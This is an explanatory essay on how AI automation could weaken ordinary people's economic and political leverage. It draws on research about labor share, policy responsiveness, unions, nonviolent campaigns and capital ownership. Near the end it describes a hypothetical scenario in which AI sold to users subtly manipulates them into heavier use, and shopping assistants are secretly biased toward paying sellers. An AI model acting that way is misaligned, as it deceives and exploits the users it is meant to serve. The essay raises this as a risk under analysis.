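In the United States, the labor share recently fell while real pay rose. Bernstein's accounting rule is that the labor share changes by the growth in pay minus inflation minus productivity growth. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, Bureau of Labor Statistics data show hourly pay up 4.5%, the price of business output up 4.1% and productivity up 2.1%. The labor share therefore fell by about 1.7%, or nearly one percentage point. But consumer prices rose more slowly than wages, so real hourly pay grew by 1.0%.

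Autor and Kausik make a stronger claim, which is that automation can raise wages *by* lowering the labor share. They write the wage as

*ln w = ln λ + ln y(k, λ)*

where *y* is output per hour and *k* is the amount of capital per hour of work. Cutting the labor share by 1% costs workers 1% directly. If giving more of the work to machines also raises output per hour by more than 1%, workers still come out ahead. Wages are highest at the point where these two effects balance, and that point depends only on *k*. For the United States, they estimate that lowering the labor share by 1%, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise average wages by 2.4%. On their figures, the falling share produced about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

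The size of that estimate is somewhat suspect because the formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour, so the result depends on the unit used to measure capital. American workers have roughly $270 of capital for each hour they work in a year. Measuring that capital in thousands of dollars, with the other numbers unchanged, would turn the formula's gain from a lower labor share into a loss. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets, and acknowledge that if the labor share fell because firms gained market power, wages would simply fall. The basic point still holds, since it depends only on arithmetic, and the past year's data illustrate it.

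Pay can rise even when the labor share falls sharply. If output per hour rose a hundredfold while the labor share fell from 60% to 2%, pay would more than triple. But if the share fell to zero, pay would be zero however much the economy produced. Before that point, workers could go through a long period of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers were keeping their influence.

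### Whose preferences become policy

Political scientists usually measure responsiveness by comparing what people told pollsters they wanted with what the government then did. The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored a particular change in national policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution (*M*) and at the 90th percentile (*R*), and rated how far organized interest groups were for or against (*G*). In simplified form, their model is

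*adopted = α + β<sub>M</sub>M + β<sub>R</sub>R + β<sub>G</sub>G + ε*

Support among average citizens made almost no difference to whether the government adopted a change once Gilens and Page had accounted for the affluent and interest groups. The coefficient for average citizens, *β<sub>M</sub>*, was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

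This result doesn't prove that America is an oligarchy, although newspapers reported it that way. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, and their preferences have a correlation of about 0.78 across the questions. Taken alone, the preferences of average citizens predict policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. The estimate drops sharply only when the model is used to separate their influence from that of affluent Americans, and small errors in measuring either group's opinions can affect the result. The full model also explains only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

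Peter Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that ordinary people would get much of what they want even if politicians listened only to the rich, because the two groups' preferences move together so closely. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the 1,779 policy questions Gilens and Page had used and found that majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page replied that a simple count of majorities obscures the questions where the groups differed substantially, since on many of the 185 they were only a few points apart. In Gilens's earlier work, policy followed the affluent much more clearly when the gap was at least ten points.

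Both sides have a point, and the critics' account is not very reassuring in the long run. If ordinary people get what they want because richer people happen to agree with them, they are protected only while that agreement lasts. At present, a household at the 90th percentile and one in the middle both live mainly on wages. If AI left richer households living on capital and middle-income ones on government payments, they would probably agree less about policy, including taxes.

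Policy can follow the opinions of richer citizens more closely even in countries with less inequality and less private money in politics. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer (2021), in *Not Just Money*, found that German policy between 1980 and 2013 followed the opinions of richer citizens and had no relationship, or even a negative one, with those of the poor. Wouter Schakel found a similar gap in the Netherlands, as did Ruben Mathisen in Norway. The influence of richer citizens may not explain all of these gaps. Mads Elkjær (2020), in *What Drives Unequal Policy Responsiveness?*, argues from Danish data that richer people know more about the economy, so their opinions shift with the same conditions that governments are reacting to.

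Elkjær and Michael Baggesen Klitgaard later reviewed this literature systematically in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*. On average, the estimates show policy responding more to the rich, but they vary a good deal with how researchers set up their models. It seems safe to say that richer citizens get their way somewhat more often in most of the democracies studied, though how much more often is still unclear.

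### From economic weight to political influence

These studies rank people by income, so they treat a surgeon and a landlord with the same income as the same kind of citizen. Since most people near the 90th percentile live on salaries, the studies mainly compare well-paid workers with other workers. None of them tests whether governments listen to labor because the economy depends on it, which is the claim the argument about AI relies on.

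Nobody appears to have tested directly whether governments become less responsive to workers when the labor share falls. Autor and Kausik cite research by Marta Guerriero that mineral-rich economies typically have low labor shares and poor records on democratic freedom. That correlation is consistent with such an effect, but it has the same problems as the oil evidence, including the possibility that autocracy came first and kept wages down. A proper test would need comparable measures of responsiveness for many countries over several decades. It would also have to account for reverse causation, because a government that responds to workers can increase the labor share by raising the minimum wage or strengthening unions.

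The timing of the American data allows a crude test. Nearly all of Gilens and Page's questions come from years when the labor share was close to its postwar norm of 63%, yet they found that the average citizen had hardly any independent influence. If their estimate is even roughly right, a high labor share isn't enough to make a government responsive. A very low one could still make a government much less responsive, and these data can't rule that out because the labor share has never been very low.

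The evidence on unions is better. Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller (2021), in *Reducing Unequal Representation*, combined the opinions of 223,000 survey respondents with votes in the US House of Representatives and administrative records of union membership in each district. In most places representatives responded more to their richer constituents, but where unions were strong they responded about equally to rich and poor. Districts with strong unions differ from others in many ways, but the result held when Becher and Stegmueller controlled for economic structure and when they used only differences in union strength that history and geography could explain.

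Patrick Flavin (2018) found the same pattern across American states in *Labor Union Strength and the Equality of Political Representation*. States with more union members weighed citizens' opinions more equally, but states where unions gave more money to campaigns did not. This suggests that unions matter mostly by getting their members to take part in politics. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018), by James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson, supports this reading. It compares neighboring counties across state borders where only one state had passed a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions by letting workers they represent avoid paying fees. After these laws passed, turnout fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 points, and fewer people from working-class jobs held office.

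Strikes aside, the evidence that workers influence policy is strongest for organizing and voting, and less clear for the threat to stop producing. This is mildly good news for people without jobs, since pensioners or tenants can also organize and vote. But other groups would struggle to copy unions, which recruit people who already meet every day and can win them raises as well as laws. Union membership had also fallen from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to around a tenth long before AI threatened anyone's job, and fewer jobs would leave unions with fewer people to recruit.

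### How much paid work AI has replaced

AI's ability to do paid work has improved very quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of the next models in its table.

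The 41% success rate is for self-contained digital projects, not jobs in general, and a client who hires an AI still has to notice which results are among the 59% that fall short. But in the leverage formula, workers' leverage depends on whether a substitute exists when they threaten to withdraw. A substitute that succeeds two times in five and costs very little may already be a problem for a freelance designer bargaining over a fee.

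The effect on employment is harder to see. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

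The report names AI as a possible cause, and the pattern fits, since it is easier to leave a job unfilled than to dismiss someone. But in early 2023 AI could do very little white-collar work on its own. Interest rates had just risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so some of the gap must have other causes. The national totals don't yet look like mass replacement either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose by 0.2% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and productivity grew at about its long-run rate.

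If employers do replace people mainly by not hiring them, workers could lose leverage without much resistance. A graduate who never gets a job doesn't have the former colleagues, and perhaps the union, that someone who loses a job can turn to. The employees who remain may not feel threatened until few of them are left.

### Acemoglu on jobs and democracy

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks large-scale job loss would endanger democracy. He told *Fortune* in February that American democracy won't last if the country keeps eliminating jobs and widening the gap between rich and poor (Angelo, 2026, *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’*). He suggested that wealth taxes may be necessary but would not be enough, because workers of every skill level need a way to take part in growth. In an August interview about his book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, he told Lichtenberg (2026,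 *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*) that shared prosperity was the main promise that had held liberal democracy together. He doubts liberal democracy could survive if half or more of the population became jobless and felt "dispensable".

In Angelo's article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, gave the standard reply that new technology has always destroyed some jobs and created better ones, and that few people would want to do the work of a century ago. He also worries that regulating AI would help China. So far the figures fit Thierer's view better than Acemoglu's. American companies laid off 1.2 million people in 2025, and only a little over 50,000 of those layoffs, about 4%, were directly related to AI. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that employment in customer service had barely moved. But Thierer's reply gives no reason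 to think democracy would be safe if the jobs did disappear, and the historical pattern he relies on comes from machines that could not also do most of the new jobs.

Acemoglu's argument also differs from Kulveit and colleagues' because it depends on citizens ceasing to believe in democracy, not on governments ceasing to need citizens. People could lose that belief while they still had plenty of power to disrupt democracy. The Great Depression shows that mass unemployment alone doesn't determine whether democracy survives. Around a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, and the country responded with an election landslide and the New Deal, whereas German democracy collapsed in the same year. Still, the unemployed of the 1930s could expect employers to want them again when the economy recovered.

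There is some survey evidence for the attitudes that worry Acemoglu. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system is rigged. This link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status, and weaker among those who worked mainly for the money. The survey can't show which belief came first, since people who already distrust politicians may also be more pessimistic about AI. But if the fear of losing work comes first, governments could face a political backlash well before they stop needing workers.

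## Strikes, boycotts and mass noncooperation

Voters can punish a government that lets their jobs disappear. The political scientist Gene Sharp thought people could always put pressure on a government, even where elections count for little, by refusing to cooperate with it. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that a ruler's power comes entirely from other people, who accept his authority, work for him, lend him their skills, hand over money and punish people on his orders. If enough of them stop, he can no longer govern.

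### How noncooperation works

Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, from petitions and marches to sit-ins. Strikes, boycotts and tax refusal belong to a large group he called noncooperation, which relies most directly on the target's need for people. When workers walk out, production stops, and owners who are losing money may settle or press the government to settle. When shoppers stay away, merchants start asking for a compromise. When officials stop processing paperwork, ministers can't carry out their decisions. Sharp thought such campaigns rarely changed a ruler's views. More often the ruler decided that conceding would be less harmful to him than holding out, or lost the ability to hold out.

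The first people to feel the pressure are often not the campaign's main targets. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, gives the example of South Africa, where many white business owners voiced support for the anti-apartheid movement after foreign sanctions and waves of Black-led strikes and boycotts. Black South Africans had no vote in national elections, but these businesses needed them as workers and customers.

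The peace researcher Johan Galtung based a criticism of Sharp on this indirect route. Some rulers hardly depend on the people they oppress, especially if they would rather have the land without its inhabitants. The oppressed then have to work through others whom the ruler does need and who are willing to act on their behalf. Sharp's theory also holds only as long as running a country requires people. If machines could do the work, collect the revenue and make the arrests, the oppressed would have nobody to work through.

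### What the campaign data show

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who had studied terrorism, came across claims like Sharp's at a workshop in 2006 and suspected that they rested on a few famous successes. Another participant, Maria Stephan, suggested testing the claims. Their paper *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or secede, so the data don't include strikes over pay or movements such as the American civil rights movement.

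The 2008 article "Why Civil Resistance Works" counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. A campaign that won significant concessions without reaching its goal was a limited success. The article found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

Large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chance of success when the government used violence against it. But such defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without them. That is mildly encouraging for a future in which machines replace soldiers, although rulers in those cases still had to worry that their troops might defect next.

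The best-known finding came in a 2013 talk, when Chenoweth reported that no government in the data had withstood a campaign that mobilized 3.5% of the population at its peak, which would be nearly 12 million people in the United States today. Activists took this up as a rule, but Chenoweth warned against reading it that way in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020). The figure describes past movements, and most successful ones never reached it. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) names Brunei and Bahrain as exceptions to the 2013 finding.

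Bahrain is the more instructive exception. Over 6% of its population took part at the peak of the uprising that began in 2011. Saudi Arabia sent troops to help the monarchy, which had long recruited many of its police from abroad. Migrants did most of the work in the private sector, and when Bahrainis went on a general strike, employers dismissed more than 4,000 people. The government could therefore manage without the protesters better than most governments could.

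### Disputes about the data

Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged the main weakness of their data. Historians and journalists record large movements, so a nonviolent campaign that the police crush in its first week may leave no record, whereas a failed armed revolt usually leaves one. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq looked for missing cases in South America and found 13. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the data left out some cases, but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for including cases.

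Campaigns are also hard to classify. Many movements have both peaceful and armed wings, as the African National Congress did, and a single label doesn't show which wing was responsible for the outcome.

Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much the omissions matter, using the eight main statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. In three of the eight, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant on its own. Dworschak then took the fullest of the other five, which covers 134 campaigns, and added invented nonviolent failures that resembled real ones. Adding a single failure usually made the result insignificant.

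This model, however, compares campaigns with the same number of participants. Nonviolent campaigns are thought to win largely because they attract more people, so holding size constant removes part of the effect. When Dworschak dropped this control, the nonviolent advantage grew and could withstand the addition of more failed campaigns, although unmeasured differences between the campaigns could still explain the advantage.

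In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) report that the book misstated some results and conclude that the data do not clearly support a large advantage for nonviolence. Chenoweth and Stephan posted corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists an August 2026 reply to skeptics, with a title describing the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

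Most of this dispute is about whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones, but whether governments give way when people stop cooperating matters more here. The data don't measure this directly because "nonviolent" covers everything from a general strike to a march. The 53% figure probably overstates how often such campaigns work. Even so, nobody in the debate denies that dozens of governments have fallen or given up territory after unarmed campaigns.

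### Why success rates have fallen

Unarmed campaigns have become more common and less successful. By Chenoweth's count, 65% of them succeeded in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34% have, compared with 8% of armed campaigns.

Chenoweth blames the recent decline in the success of nonviolent campaigns mostly on changes in the movements. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% after 2010. Social media make it easy to gather a crowd at short notice, so movements rely on demonstrations and neglect general strikes, which take longer to organize but do more economic damage. More than half of recent movements also had a violent fringe, which gives governments an excuse for repression.

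By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on what governments do. Harvard Magazine reports that soldiers and police now defect less often because rulers purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, train their forces not to sympathize with crowds, and borrow troops from allies.

### Who has to take part

If noncooperation works by depriving rulers of something they need, it should matter who stops cooperating as well as how many. Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig tested this in *Who Revolts?* (2019) by recording which social groups dominated opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes were more likely than other movements to bring democracy, and the result was more robust for industrial workers. They argue that these groups have reason to want democracy and the means to fight for it. Factory workers in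 particular can organize through unions and stop production.

Other studies have found similar patterns. Charles Butcher and Isak Svensson (2016), in *Manufacturing Dissent*, found that large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to begin in countries where manufacturing made up more of the economy. Butcher, John Laidlaw Gray and Liesel Mitchell (2018), in *Striking It Free?*, link the participation of organized labor to better outcomes for civil resistance. Industrial countries differ from agricultural ones in many other ways, so none of these studies isolates the effect of the threat to stop work. Together, they still fit the theory better than any of the research on the labor share.

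They also suggest that noncooperation could weaken even if people stay just as willing to protest. Factory jobs have been shrinking as a share of employment in rich countries for decades, and most office workers are harder to organize.

Factors other than participants' economic importance also help campaigns succeed. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, reports a strong association between young people's participation and the success of nonviolent campaigns, although few governments depend heavily on students' work. Perhaps young people are more willing to take risks, or soldiers are more reluctant to shoot them.

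### The Iranian oil strike

In 1978 oil funded most of the Iranian government's budget, so the shah's regime needed little from taxpayers but depended on oil workers. That October around 37,000 of them went on strike, and production fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million.

The government sent in troops, arrested strike leaders and threatened to dismiss other strikers. Many returned to work in November and output partly recovered, but in December they walked out again and exports stopped. The armed forces could occupy a refinery but had too few technicians to run the whole industry. Foreign specialists might have filled some of the gap, but many left the country after gunmen killed an American oil executive. The shah fled in January 1979.

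The oil strikers were about one in every thousand Iranians, far below 3.5%. Millions of people also marched, and bank employees and civil servants struck too, so nobody can say how much the oil strike achieved by itself. But it cut off the government's main income, which marches could not do. The strikers helped remove a dictator, but they could not stop the Islamic Republic that replaced him from soon suppressing their independent workers' councils.

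A small group can hold this much power if it does work that nobody else can do. Chenoweth describes a milder example from Hong Kong in February 2020. Hospital staff, who would have been very hard to replace at the start of an epidemic, went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China against the new coronavirus. The government closed all but three crossings.

AI threatens exactly this advantage, though an oil state that ran its wells and refineries with machines might still need whoever maintained them.

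### The Montgomery bus boycott

Boycotters withhold money instead of work, so the target has to replace customers rather than workers. In December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stopped riding the city's segregated buses after police arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her seat. They made up about three quarters of the passengers. The bus company raised fares and cut routes, but it couldn't replace the riders it had lost. White residents who owned cars had no reason to start taking the bus, and a local bus line can't find customers in another city.

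The Montgomery boycotters replaced the bus service with a car pool of hundreds of vehicles, which let people keep their jobs while they stayed off the buses for more than a year.

In April 1956 the bus company announced that its drivers would no longer enforce segregation. The city government, which didn't depend on bus fares and had few Black voters, went to court to make the drivers continue. Segregation on the buses ended that December only because the US Supreme Court had upheld a ruling against it in a separate lawsuit that four Black women had brought. The boycott therefore changed the policy of the company, which needed Black passengers, but not that of city officials. It also drew national attention and kept the community organized while the lawyers worked. Without a court willing to rule against the city, though, the boycotters might have had to settle for much less.

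### Disruption by people nobody needs

People can also cause trouble by being physically present, even if nobody needs their work or money. They can block a road, occupy an office or stand outside an official's house.

The unemployed of the Great Depression are a good test of whether protest can work for people whom employers don't need. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward describe in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) how crowds in American cities besieged relief offices until officials paid out, and carried evicted families' furniture back into their homes. In Chicago in August 1931, police killed three people at an eviction protest, and the mayor suspended evictions. Piven and Cloward argue that such disorder won relief money when the unemployed had little else to bargain with.

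Those officials had other reasons to give way, since most of the unemployed could vote and had relatives who worked. Still, the case suggests people can win concessions through disruption after employers stop needing them. Automating ordinary jobs would weaken this power less than it would weaken strikes.

Blocking a road would achieve less if automated policing made crowds easy to clear, and shaming officials works only if they care what the audience thinks. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that violence against peaceful protesters often backfires because it outrages the public, divides the regime's supporters and provokes condemnation abroad. A government that controls the news can prevent some of that outrage. If it also did not need its citizens' cooperation, their outrage would do it less harm.

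### Strikes over AI

Some workers have already struck over AI and won worthwhile terms. About 11,500 Hollywood film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Their settlement let studios use AI but barred them from treating its output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use it. AI in 2023 could not write a usable script for a television series, so the studios had no substitute for the strikers.

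Video game performers struck in July 2024, partly because studios could use AI to copy their voices or movements. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, suspended the strike in June 2025, and members approved a new contract the following month. The contract immediately raised pay by about 15% and required studios to get performers' consent before using their digital replicas. It also lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, so studios can't use their replicas to make new material.

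That last term protects performers' power to strike as well as their jobs. A synthetic voice that copies nobody in particular could still weaken that power, because the studio would not need any performer's consent to use it. These contracts also last only about three years, and AI will be better each time the unions renegotiate.

### Will people resist in time?

Jedlička considers strikes like these the beginning of something larger, which Kulveit and colleagues mostly leave out of their account. Workers under threat from AI are often highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than earlier victims of automation did. They can also act before AI replaces them, because people act on what they expect. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists. Whether the public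 blames AI for a round of layoffs also matters more than whether AI caused them.

By the same reasoning, the resisters would face opposition. Jedlička imagines that employees, suppliers and others whose living depends on the AI industry would form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" and defend the industry against people it had displaced. Such conflict makes the future harder to predict, but we can't infer from it who would win.

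Jedlička's historical examples are mixed on that point. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–12, lost after Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and the government sent thousands of troops. Farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots around 1830 had more effect, though not the effect they wanted. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that the riots helped reformers win seats in the 1831 election, which led to the Great Reform Act the next year. The Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men and left the laborers without it.

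The best reply to Jedlička is that automation can make strikes a bigger threat before it makes them a smaller one, because it angers people into acting together while reducing the damage they can do by stopping work. Suppose a strike would cost employers 100 if everyone joined, but workers have only a 10% chance of holding together, so the expected cost is 10. Once machines can do 40% of the work, a full strike would cost 60, but anger might raise the chance of one to 42%, for an expected cost of about 25. When machines can do 90% of the work, a full strike would cost only 10, so even if the chance rose to 82%, the expected cost would be about 8.

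The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Workers' bargaining power could rise in the early stages of automation and collapse later, so a wave of successful strikes would not show that people were safe. Workers who use their strongest years to win a pay rise or a three-year contract will have to bargain again from a weaker position. They would do better to demand something they can keep without striking again, such as part ownership of the machines.

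## Consumers and owners of capital

Workers who owned part of the machines would have an income even if nobody needed their labor. They would still be customers, so companies would have a reason to make what they wanted. People could therefore influence production through spending and investing after wages disappear, as long as the money keeps reaching them.

### Whose spending counts

If more people start buying oat milk, shops sell out, the profit on each carton rises, and companies switch land, machines and staff to making more of it. The customers don't have to organize or even know about one another. People without money don't have this effect, however great their need, which helps explain why drug companies have invested so little in diseases that mainly affect the very poor.

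Consumer spending made up 67.6% of American GDP in the third quarter of 2026, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026). It is much less clear who does the spending. The research firm Moody's Analytics estimates that the richest tenth of Americans by income accounted for 45.8% of consumer spending in 2025, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported. The common claim that they account for nearly half comes from an earlier Moody's estimate of 49.2%, made before the firm changed its method to account for taxes. In the government's main survey of household spending, their share was 22.9% in 2024.

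Both methods have faults. Moody's uses wealth data to estimate how much each income group saves and counts the rest of the group's after-tax income as spending, instead of observing purchases. The economist Antoine Levy objects that the top tenth probably receives only 30–37% of after-tax income and saves more of it than others, so its share of spending must be lower still. The survey understates that share. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, notes that the survey captures less than 60% of the spending in the national accounts and surely misses many billionaires. A government prototype that combines the survey with the national accounts puts the top tenth's share at 25.7% in 2023, about the same as in 2000.

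The top tenth of households probably accounts for between a quarter and a third of consumer spending. A household in that group spends 2.7 times as much as the average household below it by the survey's figures, and 7.6 times as much by Moody's. Production therefore already responds more to rich people's wishes than to other people's, though how much more is uncertain.

### Do companies need prosperous customers?

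People often cite Henry Ford to argue that companies can't let most people become poor, because nobody would be left to buy their products. Ford roughly doubled his workers' pay to $5 a day in 1914 because they kept quitting. The company had hired some 50,000 people in 1913 just to keep about 14,000 jobs filled. Ford later said that high wages created customers, but the company built more than 200,000 cars in 1914, so sales to its own 14,000 or so workers could not have paid for the raise.

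Suppose a company raises its workers' pay by $1 million in total. If the workers spend 1% of the raise on the company's products, and the company makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it gets back $2,000. Each company would like other employers to pay its customers well, but loses money by raising its own workers' pay. In Olson's account, subjects who want to remove a ruler have the same problem.

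An agreement among all companies to pay more wouldn't solve this. A shopkeeper who hands out money from the till so that people can buy his stock gets the money back but loses the stock. Recessions are different, because extra spending can bring idle machines back into use and raise profits. Governments sometimes send people money for this reason, but they could also increase spending by buying weapons or building power plants.

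The argument works better as a prediction about politics. A supermarket chain would gain if the government taxed the owners of data centers and gave the money to shoppers, so it might lobby for such a tax. A company that sells mainly to other companies would have no such reason to lobby.

### Other sources of demand

The American economy has boomed when consumer spending was a much smaller share of GDP than it is now. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* puts that share at 69.3% in 1940 and about 53% in 1942, and Marketplace reports that it was under half in 1944. The government was buying tanks and aircraft instead, and it needed people to build and operate them, so Americans kept their leverage. Nor does a large consumer share show that people are prosperous. A collapse in investment raised it to 81.8% in 1932, when millions of people had no work.

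Investment can also replace consumer demand. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Investment contributed 3.74 percentage points of this, consumer spending 2.78 and government 0.97, while trade subtracted 3.21, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate* (2026). The investment figure overstates the benefit to American producers, since companies imported many of their computer chips. The government's first estimate, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), also attributes much of the rise in investment to inventories, which companies can't keep building up indefinitely.

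Companies invest because they expect to sell something later, but the final customers needn't be workers. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky made this point in 1905. He imagined machines replacing every worker but one, and argued that production could continue undisturbed because capitalists would buy the whole output, as machines and as goods for themselves. Such an economy would, however, be hard to keep in balance.

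Wealthy buyers may already be making up for weak demand from everyone else. Fortune (2026) reported a Moody's estimate that spending by the top fifth of households grew 4% after inflation in the year to early 2026, while spending by the other 80% didn't grow. Economists quoted in Marketplace's *The economy grew 3.4% this summer* (2026) think much of the wealth behind higher-income spending comes from AI-driven gains in share prices. If so, AI is supporting consumer demand by enriching shareholders.

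### An economy of 100 units

A hypothetical economy of 100 households that produces 100 units a year shows how much depends on ownership. At first, wages total 60 and capital income is 40. Then machines take over most of the work, so wages fall to 10 and capital income rises to 90. All households share the wages equally. Each spends its first 0.8 units of income on everyday goods, such as food and housing, and splits the rest equally between luxuries and new machines.

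| Who owns the capital | Total wages | Everyday goods | Luxuries | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All households equally | 60 or 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten households | 60 | 62 | 19 | 19 |
| Ten households | 10 | 17 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Companies that reinvest all profits | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Companies that reinvest all profits | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

If everyone owns an equal share, each household has 1 unit to spend both before and after, and the economy keeps producing the same things. If ten households own all the capital, each of the other ninety sees its income fall from 0.6 to 0.1, and the economy makes far fewer everyday goods and more luxuries and machines. If companies keep all their profits and spend them on machines, only 10 units of output go to people.

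In every case, companies sell all 100 units, so the fall in wages doesn't leave them short of customers. With wages at 10% of output, the economy would have to grow sixfold before households living on wages could buy as much as they used to. AI might make that much growth possible, and the economy that reinvests everything might reach that size soonest.

### Income without wages

Davidson's reply to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies on people continuing to own the capital after their wages disappear. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to people. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because people can quickly build more computers and run more AI workers. If AI systems still earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

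Davidson also sees no reason why competition would turn AI systems into owners, since a person can let AI run a business without any oversight and still keep the profits.

This is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a compatible result. In its model, once AI can do all essential work, computers and robots become the scarcest thing the economy needs, and the share of income going to this hardware rises towards 100%, but people could own all of the hardware.

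But most people own very little capital. Davidson himself says that only "a small fraction" of people will own capital. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). The bottom half of American households owns about 2.5% of the country's wealth, up from 0.4% in 2011, according to *K-Shaped Economy* (Roberts, 2026).

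Suppose capital income in the economy of 100 units follows this distribution. When total wages are 60, the average household in the bottom half gets 0.6 from work and 0.02 from capital. When wages fall to 10, it gets 0.1 from work and 0.045 from capital, so its income drops by more than three quarters. The household has kept its property and capital is no more concentrated than before, but it is poorer because most income now comes from capital, and it owns very little.

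People in countries that own few AI companies would be in a worse position. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within such a country would be the same whether AI income went to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. The country's government would also find that income harder to tax. Even where governments could tax it, Davidson's answer depends on whether they would pass the money on, and whether they would respect small shareholders' property once those shareholders had no leverage.

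### When AI decides what to buy and build

People could also keep their money but lose much of their influence over what it pays for. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to let AI choose investments, suppliers and employees, and consumers to rely on it for product recommendations. Financial markets might become too fast for people to take part in.

People can benefit from delegating these decisions. Someone whose pension is in an index fund usually doesn't know which factories it finances, but still benefits from the profits. A good shopping assistant could help people get more of what they want. Its random mistakes would largely cancel out over millions of purchases, but a consistent bias would not. If sellers paid the assistant's developer to favor their products, small nudges could redirect a great deal of production.

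Davidson takes this possibility seriously. In the scenario he built to test his view, companies sell subtly addictive AI that manipulates people into using it more, and society comes to accept AI systems spending resources on projects of no value to anyone. Careful investors can keep their share of the economy only by using the same untrustworthy AI, and they become a shrinking minority. The scenario requires AI that doesn't faithfully serve its users, so it doesn't refute his claim about well-aligned AI.

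Even a faithful AI manager could leave shareholders with little to spend. If it is told to maximize the company's long-run value, it may reinvest nearly everything, as in the third ownership pattern. One shareholder can get cash by selling shares, but the buyer gives up the same amount. Shareholders as a group can consume more only if companies pay out more or invest less. They could vote for bigger dividends, but founders control most of the votes at several large technology companies.

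### Competition for land and energy

A small share of an enormous output could still make everyone rich, unless AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

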